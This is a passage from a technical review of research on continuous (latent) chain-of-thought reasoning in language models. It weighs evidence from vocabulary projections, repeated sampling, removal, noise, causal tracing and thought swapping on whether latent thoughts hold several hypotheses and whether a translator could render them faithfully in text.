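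The spread of the activations that fit a text measures how vague the text is, not how uncertain the model is. "Rex belongs to some category" fits a huge range of vectors, and every one of them might encode a single hypothesis with complete confidence. "Wug 0.4, zug 0.3, tov 0.2, mip 0.1" fits far fewer, and all of them encode uncertainty about the next step. A translator could therefore identify the vector well and still describe the model's uncertainty poorly, or the reverse.

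### Does language force the loss?

Several papers argue that text inevitably loses much of what a vector holds. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) compares upper limits on the information each can carry. N tokens from a vocabulary V carry at most N log₂|V| bits, while a vector of d numbers carries at most d times the reliable bits in each number. At just one reliable bit per number, a GPT-2 vector could hold as much as 49 tokens. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proves, under an assumption about how vectors encode meaning, that the length of a lossless text must grow in proportion to d / log|V| for each vector. It puts the advantage of vectors over text at up to 236 times for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 471 times for a 14-billion-parameter one.

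These results concern the whole vector, and they imply that any short text must correspond to many different vectors, so it can't identify one completely. But a reader who wants to know which hypotheses a vector holds doesn't need the whole vector, much of which may be irrelevant. Chen and colleagues note that vectors may also carry noise and spurious correlations. The four weights after dax take 8 bits to write down, however many dimensions the vector has.

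*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that replacing a continuous state with the nearest single token always distorts it, and that enlarging the vocabulary reduces the distortion very slowly. If the states vary along 50 dimensions, halving the distortion requires a vocabulary 33 million times as large. But a factor of 33 million is only 25 bits, and two GPT-2 tokens can carry 31, so in an ideal code, two more tokens would reduce the distortion as much as the larger vocabulary would. English is far from an ideal code, but a description in English can also use more words.

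Language therefore doesn't force a translator to tell a single story. The loss depends on how many hypotheses there are, whether they have a structure that a text can exploit, whether the translator can distinguish steps from alternatives in the vector, and whether the text gives weights that the reader will believe. It also depends on what the translator's training rewards. Gold traces contain one solution per problem, so training on them doesn't reward writing "or". If a translator is trained so that another model can rebuild the vector from its text, mentioning zug is rewarded only if it brings the rebuilt vector closer to the original. The SelfReflect criterion does reward stating alternatives, because it judges a text by how well it conveys the spread of a model's sampled answers, but those alternative answers may differ from the hypotheses inside the vector.

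## Reading continuous thoughts through the model's vocabulary

The losses calculated so far arise only if a vector holds several hypotheses at once. The easiest way to check is to see which words the model ranks highest at that point, and much of the published evidence for and against superposition comes from such readings. The results conflict, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers have counted different things as alternatives.

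### The search tree in Coconut

Hao and colleagues made the first case for superposition in Coconut by stopping its latent reasoning after k thoughts, with k from 0 to 6, and having the same model write out the remaining steps. They could do this because the staged training teaches the model to continue in words after any number of thoughts. They then measured how probable each concept was as the next one in the text. The concepts' made-up names take several tokens each, so they multiplied the probabilities of each name's tokens.

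Their main example is a question about Alex, who is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. After one thought, the most probable next concept was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which is one step on from grimpus, not from lempus. A search that committed to the best candidate at each step would have continued from lempus. Hao and colleagues therefore interpreted this as breadth-first search, with the probabilities as estimates of how promising each node is. Across the test set, the probabilities of the top three candidates were closer together after the first thought than after the second. The estimates were more accurate for nodes near the ends of the graph, where less searching remained.

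These are probabilities for the next word of a text, and any language model spreads its probability when the next word is uncertain. The model can still read the whole prompt while it writes, so it could find Alex's four categories there even if the thought held none of them. An even guess among the four would give each 0.25, not far below 0.33. A model that had already found the answer by a shortcut could also name rorpus at the second step. Ruling out these explanations would require the same measurement on a matched model without continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues tested a model of this kind, with a fixed placeholder token in place of every thought, and it scored 96.6% on ProsQA, compared with 97.0% for Coconut.

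### Soft Thinking follows its top token

Soft Thinking feeds the model a mixture of tokens, but whether that mixture survives needs to be tested. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the logit lens to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers, as it solved maths problems. They measured the entropy of the projected distribution at five layers, once every 50 steps. Entropy was almost identical for Soft Thinking and ordinary written reasoning. In both cases it was high in the early and middle layers and close to zero in the last.

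Two separately generated chains may differ in content, so the researchers also changed one input at a time, replacing a single mixture with the embedding of its most probable token and leaving everything before it alone. The hidden states with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. In the middle layers, the KL divergence between the projected distributions fell to about 0.0001.

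That similarity is less impressive than it looks, because the mixtures were, on average, already close to a single token. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats (0.26 bits), roughly that of two tokens weighted 95 to 5. Where the entropy was higher, the competing tokens were often prepositions or punctuation marks. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore repeated the test with equal weights on the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens, and the hidden states still became nearly the same as those for the top token alone. But the other tokens did have some effect. With three equally weighted tokens, accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems fell from 97.1% to 94.0%, and the chains grew about 25% longer.

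Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, where they looked specifically at forks whose candidates lead to different continuations. Using nearly a million steps from QwQ-32B, they compared the model's next prediction after a mixture with its predictions after the top token alone and after the second token alone. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was usually close to zero for the top token and often close to its maximum for the second.

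At the forks, they gave the two tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the same as wug and zug in the Rex example. They then checked, layer by layer, how many of the words favoured after the mixture were also favoured after each token alone. Both continuations were visible in the first two or three layers. After that, the overlap with the first token's continuation rose to 100%, while the overlap with the second's declined. In the Rex example, the model would start to process both wug and zug, then drop zug within the same pass.

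To see what this does to a whole chain, Wu and colleagues strung together the top token from every Soft Thinking step. They compared the result with the text the model writes under greedy decoding, where it always picks the most probable token, using ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. Soft Thinking's text was closer to the greedy text than ordinary text with randomly sampled tokens was. Some of that difference is expected, because sampling adds randomness and Soft Thinking has none. The score also fell as the chains got longer, so the less probable tokens do eventually change the reasoning.

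QwQ-32B averaged 80.1% across eight benchmarks with Soft Thinking, compared with 82.6% with greedy decoding and 82.4% with sampling. When Wu and colleagues added random noise to the mixing weights, the Soft Thinking average rose to 83.0%. The noise can change which token has the largest weight, so different runs can produce different chains even if each run follows only one. Kim and colleagues point out that mixing tokens at each step doesn't necessarily preserve the variety of complete solutions that repeated sampling can explore.

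### Fine-tuned Coconut models start with the answer

Coconut's vectors don't have to be mixtures of tokens, so Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read them by vocabulary projection. They sorted the names in each ProsQA puzzle into four groups: the correct next step, its wrong neighbours, the final answer and all other names. In the Rex example, after dax, the first three groups would be wug, zug and blicket, respectively. At each step, they calculated each group's share of the names' total probability.

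In a GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next step ranked highest until the end, when the final answer did. In a GPT-2 fine-tuned with Coconut, the final answer dominated from the first thought onwards. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then removed all the thoughts and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers. Accuracy was 99.0% with or without thoughts. In three SmolLM2 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most 1.0 percentage point. The researchers conclude that the model works out the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from thought to thought. An earlier version of the paper, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, reported 96.6% accuracy without thoughts, which still leaves little room for the thoughts to improve accuracy.

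This account doesn't fit 17 of 500 test questions, which the model answered correctly only when it had its continuous thoughts. On these, the final answer received only 25–35% of the probability assigned to names, and names outside the other three groups received about 70%. The thoughts may help the model reach the answer in these cases, but the projection doesn't show how.

On ProntoQA, a logic test with true-or-false answers, the model assigned the correct label a probability of about 93% before its first thought, about 60% during the thoughts, and a high probability again afterwards. A translator that took these figures literally would describe a model that became unsure and then became confident again. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think the dip doesn't reflect any productive computation.

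Other studies have looked for shortcuts. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses the logit lens to find when the correct intermediate value appears in CODI-style models working through chains of polynomial calculations, and treats an unusually early appearance as a sign of a shortcut. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) planted cues in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. Coconut models trained with cues that pointed to the right answer scored close to 100% when the test cues did the same, 13% when there were no cues, and almost zero when the cues pointed to a wrong answer. Models trained without cues scored a little over 60% in all three conditions. This shows that Coconut training doesn't prevent shortcuts, but a model that writes out its steps might also learn to rely on such a strong cue.

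### Small models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of superposition only in small models that had never been trained on ordinary text. These models solved a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, one for each node or symbol. After i thoughts, the model had to name the i-th node on the path. In the two-layer model, the correct next node had the largest share at intermediate steps, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share too. In the Rex example, wug would have the largest share, and zug would still have a substantial one. The pattern also appeared in models that had first learned to write out their steps.

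Removing the thoughts reduced the two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. The drop probably overstates how much information the thoughts carry. The model had learned to use the number of thoughts to decide which node to name, so without any it had little to prompt it to name the last one. Guessing between the two candidate answers would be right half the time, so 13.8% suggests that the model was often naming something else. The projections are better evidence that the model held alternatives.

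Deeper models depended less on their thoughts, especially when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. The table gives percentage accuracy with and without thoughts, for vectors of 768 numbers.

| Layers | Single run, with / without | Three-run average, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5 / 13.8 | 96.0 / 30.9 |
| 4 | 96.2 / 16.0 | 96.9 / 33.2 |
| 8 | 95.2 / 53.0 | 83.4 / 67.9 |
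| 12 | 91.2 / 34.1 | 71.7 / 54.4 |

These averages suggest that increasing depth sometimes induces shortcuts, contrary to the paper's conclusion. One of the four-layer models reached 61.8% without thoughts. On three-step problems, the 8- and 12-layer models also showed the final answer early, with no sign of the intermediate steps, much like the fine-tuned GPT-2.

Width helped more than depth. At about 15 million parameters each, a two-layer model of width 768 scored 96.0%, while a twelve-layer model of width 320 scored 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without them. Among two-layer models, accuracy was 64.9% at width 64, 75.4% at 256 and 91.6% at 384. The proof that one vector can hold a search offers a possible reason. Its construction needs separate dimensions for the nodes in a thought, each arrow's source and each arrow's target, so 40 tokens at right angles to one another would take at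 least 120 dimensions, plus some for positions. The trained models needed about three times that to pass 90%. But lack of width can't explain the collapse in QwQ-32B, whose vectors have 5,120 dimensions.

### Why pretrained models drop the alternatives

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to commit to one token in its last layers, because next-token prediction always has one correct answer. To test this, they gave equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens to Pythia-1B, a model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. In the fully trained model, entropy dropped sharply in the last layers. Across the earlier copies, the final entropy fell gradually as training went on. In a copy with random weights, entropy stayed near the maximum.

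The copy with random weights is a poor comparison, though. It gives nearly even predictions for any input, including a single token, so its high entropy doesn't show that it preserved the mixture. Next-token training also can't be the whole cause, since the small models that first learned to write their steps still kept alternatives.

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, measured the mixture in the hidden states instead. If h(w) is the hidden state when the input gives weight w to one token and 1 − w to another, the weight that survives is

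α(w) = ⟨h(w) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

A model that preserves the mixture has α(w) = w and scores 1 on Backour's scale, while a model that switches abruptly from one token to the other at w = 0.5 scores 0. At the final layer, Qwen3.5 models scored 0.63 with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.13 with 27 billion. Untrained copies, with random weights, scored 0.82 and 0.61. Training lowered the score in all eight models tested, from two families, and the larger models in each family preserved less of the mixture. In a simpler demonstration, Backour mixed words such as "blood", "grass" and "sky" with weights of 50%, 25% and 25% and asked the model for the colour. On average, it gave the answer "red" a probability of 99.5%.

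Even a model that preserved mixtures perfectly up to its output layer could lose them when it feeds them back. Suppose two tokens compete, with weights w and 1 − w, and let u = 2w − 1, so that u is zero for an even mixture. If neither token has a general advantage, Backour shows that one step changes u to

u_{t+1} = tanh(L u_t / 2)

where L measures how much more strongly each token favours its own continuation than its rival's. If L is above 2, any lead grows. At L = 4, a token that starts with 60% of the weight has 69% after one step, then 82%, 93% and 97%. If L is below 2, every mixture drifts towards 50–50, so that 70–30 and 30–70 become impossible to tell apart. In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, L was above 2 most of the time.

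Both outcomes can mislead a reader who wants to know the weight of each hypothesis. Above the threshold, the runner-up disappears, and below it, an even split may have started as a clear preference. The formula covers methods such as Soft Thinking, which pass the vector through a softmax at every step. Coconut doesn't do this, so its collapse needs another explanation, and the shortcut is the obvious candidate.

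### Reports of many candidates

Deng and colleagues report superposition in much larger models than the small ones trained from scratch. In their method, Latent-SFT, each thought is a weighted average of token embeddings, as in Soft Thinking, but the model learns the weights from compressed written solutions. Each thought stands for two or four tokens of the solution. A one-billion-parameter Llama scored 52.4% on GSM8k-Aug with this method, compared with 49.4% when it wrote out its steps.

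Their evidence for superposition is N_eff, the effective number of solutions. Tokens that appear in more than one solution can inflate N_eff, and their solutions have many tokens in common. One problem asks how much a woman earns by selling her ducks' eggs. The reference solution is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18, and an alternative is 3 + 4 = 7, (16 − 7) × 2 = 18. The two solutions use the same numbers except for the 9 in the first and the 7 in the second.

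Averaging the logarithms over the steps, rather than summing them as the probability of a whole sequence requires, raises N_eff further. In the earlier example, three alternatives each shared 60% of the weight with the only solution present. Summing over six steps would make each alternative only about 5% (0.6⁶) as probable as the reference, and N_eff would fall from 3.9 to 1.66, slightly below the threshold of 1.7. Deng and colleagues also point out that the runner-up is on average more than 60% as probable as the leading solution, but in this example the ratio would be 60% even with no rival solution present.

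N_eff also rose when each thought had to stand for more tokens. Superposition could cause that, but so could compression, because a thought that covers four tokens of one solution will overlap more with the other solutions. The individual tokens don't help much in deciding between these explanations. On the egg problem, the top tokens are a jumble of digits and symbols, and the model then correctly answers 18.

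In *Lapras*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions about signals such as heart recordings, using a method based on CODI and six continuous thoughts. They projected each thought onto the vocabulary and converted the average entropy H, in bits, into an effective number of tokens, 2^H, which was about 22. When the model wrote out its reasoning for the same question, entropy was close to zero at nearly all of its 140 steps.

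The figure of 22 comes from one example and counts tokens, not lines of reasoning. The thoughts aren't trained to decode into sensible words, and a small network transforms each one before it goes back into the model, so a wide spread could mean that the output layer decodes these vectors poorly. The paper's other measurement comes closer to measuring a superposition of hypotheses because it tracks the probabilities of whole answers. With written reasoning, one answer tended to have nearly all the probability from the first step, while with continuous thoughts, a second answer kept a substantial share until late. Chen, Wu and colleagues show this for only one example from each of five tasks, so the pattern is promising but not established.

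The researchers also turned the thoughts into readable text with greedy decoding, and they present the result as a way to audit the model's reasoning. If each thought holds many candidates, this single-story readout leaves out all but one. Even if such methods recover a complete written solution, they can't show the spread of candidates that the same paper reports.

Counting alternatives without the vocabulary has proved no easier. In *The Gradient Does Not See Rank*, Larson (2026) passed each thought in a CODI-style model through a 16 × 16 matrix. If separate paths occupied separate directions in the matrix, the number of paths would equal its rank, which is the number of independent directions. But cutting the matrix down to a single direction changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and three training runs reached similar accuracies, between 79% and 83%, with effective ranks of about 4,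 12 and 13. Rank therefore can't be used to count hypotheses in this model. The model may also barely use the thought positions, since an ordinary GPT-2 with no such matrix was just as insensitive when Larson made the same kind of cut to its hidden states.

### What a vocabulary reading can miss

Entropy over tokens doesn't distinguish between different lines of reasoning and different notation. Equal weights on "wug" and "zug" give an entropy of one bit, and so do equal weights on "(" and "{", although a translator could leave out the choice of bracket without losing anything of interest. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues avoided this problem in ProsQA by grouping tokens by their role in the puzzle, but that requires knowing the possible steps in advance. In open-ended maths, someone has to decide which tokens begin different lines of reasoning.

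A narrow distribution can also mislead, both because the softmax exaggerates differences and because the last layer predicts what comes next, which may not reveal everything in the hidden state. If the input mixes wug and zug, and a full stop would follow either one, the model can give the full stop nearly all the probability while both names remain in its hidden state. Near-zero entropy at the last layer is therefore weak evidence of collapse. The comparisons of whole hidden states and Wu and colleagues' results at forks are much stronger evidence.

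Alternatives may also appear and disappear before the layer that researchers read. In QwQ-32B, both continuations were visible for two or three of the 64 layers. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, entropy at the continuous thoughts was low in every layer, which makes hidden alternatives there less likely. But the model may have compared several paths while reading the question, before the first thought. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not examine that stage, so their results show where the answer is during the thoughts but not how the model found it.

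### Consequences for translators

Whether a single story is accurate depends on the model and the layer. Suppose Soft Thinking feeds the model a mixture of wug at 0.6 and zug at 0.4. A translator attached to the first or second layer should report both. By the middle layers the model has largely dropped zug, so the single story "Rex is a dax, so a wug" would leave out no serious alternative. Most Soft Thinking mixtures are close to a single token, so a list of the top tokens would convey most of what the chain contains without a trained translator.

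A single-story translation of a fine-tuned Coconut model's thoughts on ProsQA would also leave out no competing hypotheses, but it could still be false. If "blicket" dominates every thought, an accurate translation repeats "the answer is blicket" at each step. Scoring translations against the gold trace would instead give a higher score to a translator that invented the intermediate steps.

Only the small models trained from scratch give fairly clear evidence of vectors whose translation needs an "or". For these models, a translator should say that wug is ahead and zug is still possible, but the word list already shows this, with approximate weights, because each node has its own token. A trained translator would be more useful for models like those studied by Deng and colleagues and in *Lapras*, whose word lists are broad and hard to interpret. But nobody has yet established whether the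 tokens in those lists are rival hypotheses, parts of one solution or noise, so there is no agreed answer to check the translation against.

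## Sampling from, removing and replacing continuous thoughts

When word lists are ambiguous, researchers can also study the model's behaviour. They can let the model continue many times from the same thoughts and count the different results, or remove or replace the thoughts and see whether the answer changes.

### A hundred continuations from the same thoughts

Cui and colleagues ran the most direct sampling test, using a GPT-2 Coconut model on arithmetic word problems. The model first produces a few continuous thoughts. It then writes the remaining steps and the answer in text 100 times from those same thoughts, picking words at random according to their probabilities. In the comparison condition, the model writes the first steps in words too, always choosing the most probable token, and picks at random only for the rest.

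Coconut's usual training was unsuitable for this test. When Cui and colleagues stopped the latent reasoning early, the model often jumped straight to an answer, probably because the later training stages had overwritten what it learned in the earlier ones. So they kept mixing in examples from earlier stages, with stage i weighted by i + 1. At stage 3 the weights are 1 : 2 : 3 : 4, so a tenth of the examples still have a fully written solution. Mixing the stages also raised the model's ordinary accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%.

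The table gives averages per problem. In each cell, the first figure is for continuous thoughts and the second for written steps.

| Steps before sampling | Distinct next steps | Distinct final answers | At least one answer right | Majority answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.75 / 3.68 | 28.35 / 9.32 | 82.3% / 62.2% | 44.2% / 44.1% |
| 3 | 20.00 / 2.73 | 21.82 / 4.17 | 75.7% / 48.3% | 40.0% / 42.7% |
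| 5 | 15.84 / 1.27 | 15.84 / 1.37 | 69.1% / 44.1% | 39.4% / 43.6% |

A continuous thought clearly leaves many more possibilities open than a written step does. Cui and colleagues conclude that a thought can encode several possibilities, but that the model doesn't carry out a breadth-first search. The number of candidates in such a search should grow with each step, but the number of distinct final answers falls from 28.35 to 15.84, which they call implicit pruning.

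A simpler explanation for the fall is that the more steps the model has already taken, the fewer random choices remain before the answer. The same decline appears in the written condition, where it is proportionally much steeper. The count of next steps is a fairer measure, and it rises slightly, to 20.38 after two thoughts, before it falls. But after four thoughts the counts of next steps and final answers are nearly equal (17.22 and 17.74), so by then the model was mostly writing the answer straight away. With its calculation finished, it had less left to vary, whether or not it had pruned anything.

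The accuracy figures are also less informative than they look. An answer that the model gives only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples. So the 82.3% figure shows that the right answer usually had at least a small probability. The majority vote shows that the right answer was the most common one no more often than with written steps.

### Coexisting hypotheses or a vague state

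Suppose the model has produced one thought about Rex, and 60 of its 100 continuations go on to wug and 40 to zug. The thought may contain both names, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Or it may record only that the model has reached dax, in which case the model finds the two arrows in the prompt when it writes the next step and picks one at random. The samples would look the same either way, but a translator should write "wug or zug" in the first case, while "Rex is a dax" would be complete in the second.

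Cui and colleagues' counts don't distinguish between these cases, and some details favour the vaguer one. Carmen's problem has only two sensible first steps, and it is hard to think of 19 for any grade-school problem, so many of the sampled steps must be mistakes or different ways of writing the same step.

Counting distinct answers also weights rare answers the same as common ones. If a model gives one answer 85% probability and spreads the other 15% over numbers that rarely repeat, 100 samples will contain about 16 distinct answers, which is what Cui and colleagues found after five thoughts. A vector that held exactly two answers with equal weight would produce only two distinct answers.

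*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* looks for competition inside the thoughts themselves. It uses yes-or-no questions and keeps only those for which sampled runs gave both answers. At each thought, the score is the smaller of the two probabilities,

SS(t) = min(p_yes(t), p_no(t))

which is 0.5 for an even split and close to 0 once one answer dominates. When the researchers took the probabilities from the model's own scoring of the two answers, SS was low from the first thought. When they took them from a probe, a separate readout of the hidden state, SS stayed much higher and dropped only at the last thought. They suggest that the thoughts keep the losing answer available after the model's output has already tilted towards the winner.

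But a probe also gives nearly even odds when it can't detect the answer in the vector. An appendix describes the probes as simple classifiers trained to predict a run's final answer from its thoughts. In Coconut and CODI, all runs on a question share the same thoughts unless randomness is added to them. When the thoughts are the same, the classifier can't use them to predict which answer a particular run will give. High scores from the probe are therefore as consistent with a vague state as with two live hypotheses.

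### Why two studies of arithmetic seem to disagree

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) report that superposition is rare on the same kind of arithmetic problems. They projected each thought onto the vocabulary and checked whether the decoded tokens included at least two different intermediate results from the gold trace. With GPT-2, 10.7% of Coconut's thoughts and 12.6% of CODI's met this test. With a one-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 29.0% and 7.8%.

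One study can report a low figure and the other a high one without conflict, because they count different things and neither counts rival hypotheses. If a thought about Carmen's problem decodes to "30" and "40", Aswal and colleagues count it as superposition, even though the solution needs both numbers. If it decodes to "30" and "300", they don't, because 300 isn't in the gold trace, even though the two could well be rival results for the same multiplication. Cui and colleagues would count 30 and 300 as two continuations if the model ever wrote them, but they can't tell whether either number was in the thought.

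### The search pattern without the feedback

To test Coconut's apparent tree search on ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues trained a GPT-2 in the same stages as Coconut, but filled the thought positions with learned pause tokens. The inputs at these positions are the same for every question, and the model never receives its own final hidden state as an input, but it still has the extra positions for computation.

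They then repeated Hao and colleagues' measurement of next-step probabilities, using the names that the search should have reached after each number of thoughts. In Coconut, a name on the way to the target ranked first in 65.1% of puzzles after one thought and 92.9% after four. In the pause-token model, the figures were 64.9% and 97.3%. The spread among the candidates, measured as entropy as a share of its maximum, also narrowed similarly, from 0.47 to 0.14 in Coconut and from 0.51 to 0.13 in the pause-token model. So the pattern of early breadth and later focus doesn't depend on feeding vectors back.

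This doesn't prove that either model lacks superposition, since a pause-token model could also hold several candidates in its hidden states. But another measurement undermines the evidence for early breadth. After one thought, the candidate names had a combined probability that rounded to 0.00 in both models, so the high entropy describes only how the models divided that tiny probability among the names.

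Aswal and colleagues also trained a Coconut model on a randomly chosen other stage 30% of the time. This model did predict a name at that point, with 97% of the probability on the candidates after one thought. The probability was also far more concentrated, with 85% on names that lead to the target. Ranking usually improves with more thoughts, but this model's got worse, falling from 90.7% correct after one thought to 70.9% after four. The training schedule therefore influenced the apparent search more than the feedback did.

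### Removing the thoughts

If the answer doesn't depend on the thoughts, it matters little how many hypotheses they hold. Aswal and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on them by skipping them. The table shows the GPT-2 models' percentage accuracy with and without the thoughts.

| Model | ProsQA, with / without | Arithmetic, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 / 97.8 | 35.7 / 7.7 |
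| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0 / 91.8 | 30.8 / 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 / 80.0 | 41.8 / 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 / 95.6 | 26.4 / 21.4 |

On ProsQA, the result agrees with the shortcut that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found in fine-tuned models. On arithmetic, Coconut loses most of its accuracy. The mixed-stage model does better without its thoughts, presumably because its training preserved its ability to write out the steps, and written steps work better for it.

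A drop in accuracy after removal doesn't by itself show that the thoughts carried information. In the Llama version of the experiment, removing the pause tokens cut arithmetic accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%. Those tokens were the same for every problem, so their embeddings couldn't have carried any information about Carmen. The model lost the positions where it had learned to compute, and it had to answer in a format it hadn't been trained on.

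Cui and colleagues left the positions in place and added random noise to the thoughts just before the answer. The noise vectors were more than 100 times as long as a typical thought vector, so almost nothing of the original thoughts could survive. On arithmetic, GPT-2 Coconut's accuracy fell from 34.1% to 3.8%, but the Llama version's fell only from 37.0% to 20.6%, so more than half of its accuracy didn't require intact thoughts. On ProsQA, Llama Coconut scored 99.4% both with and without the noise.

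They did the same to written reasoning, adding noise to the last token before the answer, and accuracy fell to almost zero on both tasks. They take the contrast as evidence of shortcuts in the latent models. But part of the contrast must have another cause, because the ProsQA scores of 0.0% for GPT-2 and 0.4% for Llama are far below guessing. This suggests that the noise stopped the models from writing a proper answer at all.

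### Closer supervision and fewer alternatives

Training can make a model rely more on its thoughts. Coconut and CODI put few constraints on what each thought contains. CoLaR, another latent method, trains each thought to match the average of several consecutive token representations (five in these experiments) from the written solution. SIM-CoT adds a decoder during training that has to recover the written step from each thought.

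Of the four methods, CoLaR depends most on its thoughts. Without them, its arithmetic accuracy was close to zero, while CODI on Llama still reached about 30%. Noise cut CoLaR's ProsQA accuracy on Llama from 98.2% to 60.9%, not far above guessing, while the other three methods stayed at 97.6% or higher.

Cui and colleagues argue that this reliance comes with fewer alternatives, because closer supervision leaves less room for them. They let each method do all its reasoning in continuous thoughts and then sampled the answer 100 times. With GPT-2, the improved Coconut gave 15.84 distinct answers per problem and CoLaR gave 3.21. If this trade-off holds, the thoughts that matter most to the answer, which are the most useful to translate, would have the fewest alternatives to report, so a single-story translation of them would be the least misleading.

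The evidence for the trade-off is thin, though. SIM-CoT gave more distinct answers than the less supervised CODI with both base models (13.57 against 12.96 with GPT-2, and 7.46 against 6.39 with Llama). CoLaR also gave more than CODI with Llama (7.63). The evidence therefore comes mostly from CoLaR with GPT-2, which solved only 18.4% of the problems. A model can give few distinct answers because it is confidently wrong, and the number of distinct answers is a doubtful measure of how many hypotheses a vector holds.

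Cui and colleagues also found a way to remove the ProsQA shortcut without CoLaR's close supervision. They kept the mixed stages and, in the early stages, trained the model to predict only the next step instead of the whole remaining solution. This gave it less chance to learn a direct route from question to answer. The resulting Coconut model scored 93.6% without noise in its thoughts and 4.4% with it. Either change alone left the score under noise above 93%. Since 4.4% is again far below guessing, the noise must have disrupted more than the reasoning. Even so, this model would be a much better test case for a translator than the standard Coconut model, because its answers depend on its thoughts.

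### Which parts of a thought affect the answer

Causal tracing gives a more precise picture than removal. The researcher runs the model on Carmen's problem, where the answer is 70, and stores its hidden states. Next comes a run on a different problem with a different answer. In a third run, again on the other problem, the researcher copies in some of the stored states from Carmen's problem and measures how far the output moves back towards 70. Aswal and colleagues express this as

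IE = 1 − KL_patched / KL_corrupted

where KL_corrupted is the divergence between the outputs for the two problems, and KL_patched is what remains of it after the copying. A value of 1 means that the copied states fully restore the original output, and 0 means that they have no effect.

Based on the reported averages for GPT-2 Coconut on arithmetic, copying all the thoughts closes about 69% of the gap, compared with 52% for copying all the question positions. This is the best evidence in these studies that continuous thoughts carry information specific to the problem. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts closes only about 7% of the gap, while copying the question closes about 90%. In the Llama version of Coconut, copying the thoughts had almost no effect even on arithmetic, although removing them had cut accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%, so that model seems to need the thought positions more than their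 content.

Aswal and colleagues then investigated which directions within a thought matter. For each problem, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought, which gives the direction in which a small change to the vector would most affect the probability of the right answer. They collected these gradients over many problems and kept the smallest set of directions that accounted for 95% of their total squared length. For GPT-2 Coconut, this set contained about 127 of the 768 directions on arithmetic and 12 on ProsQA.

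On arithmetic, deleting a thought's component along these directions reduced accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions did not. On ProsQA, deleting the component had no effect, but multiplying it by a large factor changed more answers than doing the same along random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree, and that thoughts can have no effect on a model's answers in normal use but still change them when amplified enough. Some multipliers were as high as 100, which produces vectors unlike any the model normally encounters, so the ProsQA result is weak evidence about ordinary reasoning.

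These directions make up a small part of the vector. A Coconut thought's component along them has under 3% of the thought's length on ProsQA and about 37% on arithmetic. A translator could therefore describe most of a vector correctly and leave out everything that affects the answer. This is a particular risk for translators that learn by rebuilding the vector, if training penalises errors only by their size. Nobody yet knows what the influential directions represent. They might separate rival hypotheses or encode a single running total.

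### Replacing one thought with another

Deleting thoughts or adding heavy noise to them gives the model inputs that it never saw in training. Swapping thoughts between problems avoids this, because each replacement is a real thought. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* did this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A Coconut version of Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% with its own thoughts and 61.0% with thoughts from other questions. The swap changed 17.9% of the individual answers, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Swapping written reasoning instead lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. The models had learned to use continuous thoughts on ProntoQA, so they may never have learned to put anything useful for MMLU into them.

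Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of the thoughts in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, based on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They describe the early thoughts as "causal hubs" that steer the answer. Turning an early thought towards a vector associated with the answer changed 21.5% of answers, and a small step along the gradient changed 24.1%. But a gradient step is designed to find the most effective change, so the second result shows that the thought can influence the answer, but not that it normally does.

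Their other results suggest the opposite. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of answers. Transplanting a complete set from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas transplanting written reasoning changed 95.0%. Chang and colleagues say that the transplants transferred a reasoning plan, because the output shifted towards the donor problem's answer in 48.3% of cases. If that figure counts any rise in the donor answer's probability, chance alone would produce about 50%.

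In the most extreme case, Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to analyze chess positions by producing four continuous thoughts before writing the rest of its analysis and a move. Kshirsagar then improved the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The test measured how often the model's moves were legal on 100 positions, before and after reinforcement learning.

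| Content of the thought positions | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed average vector | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% |
| Positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

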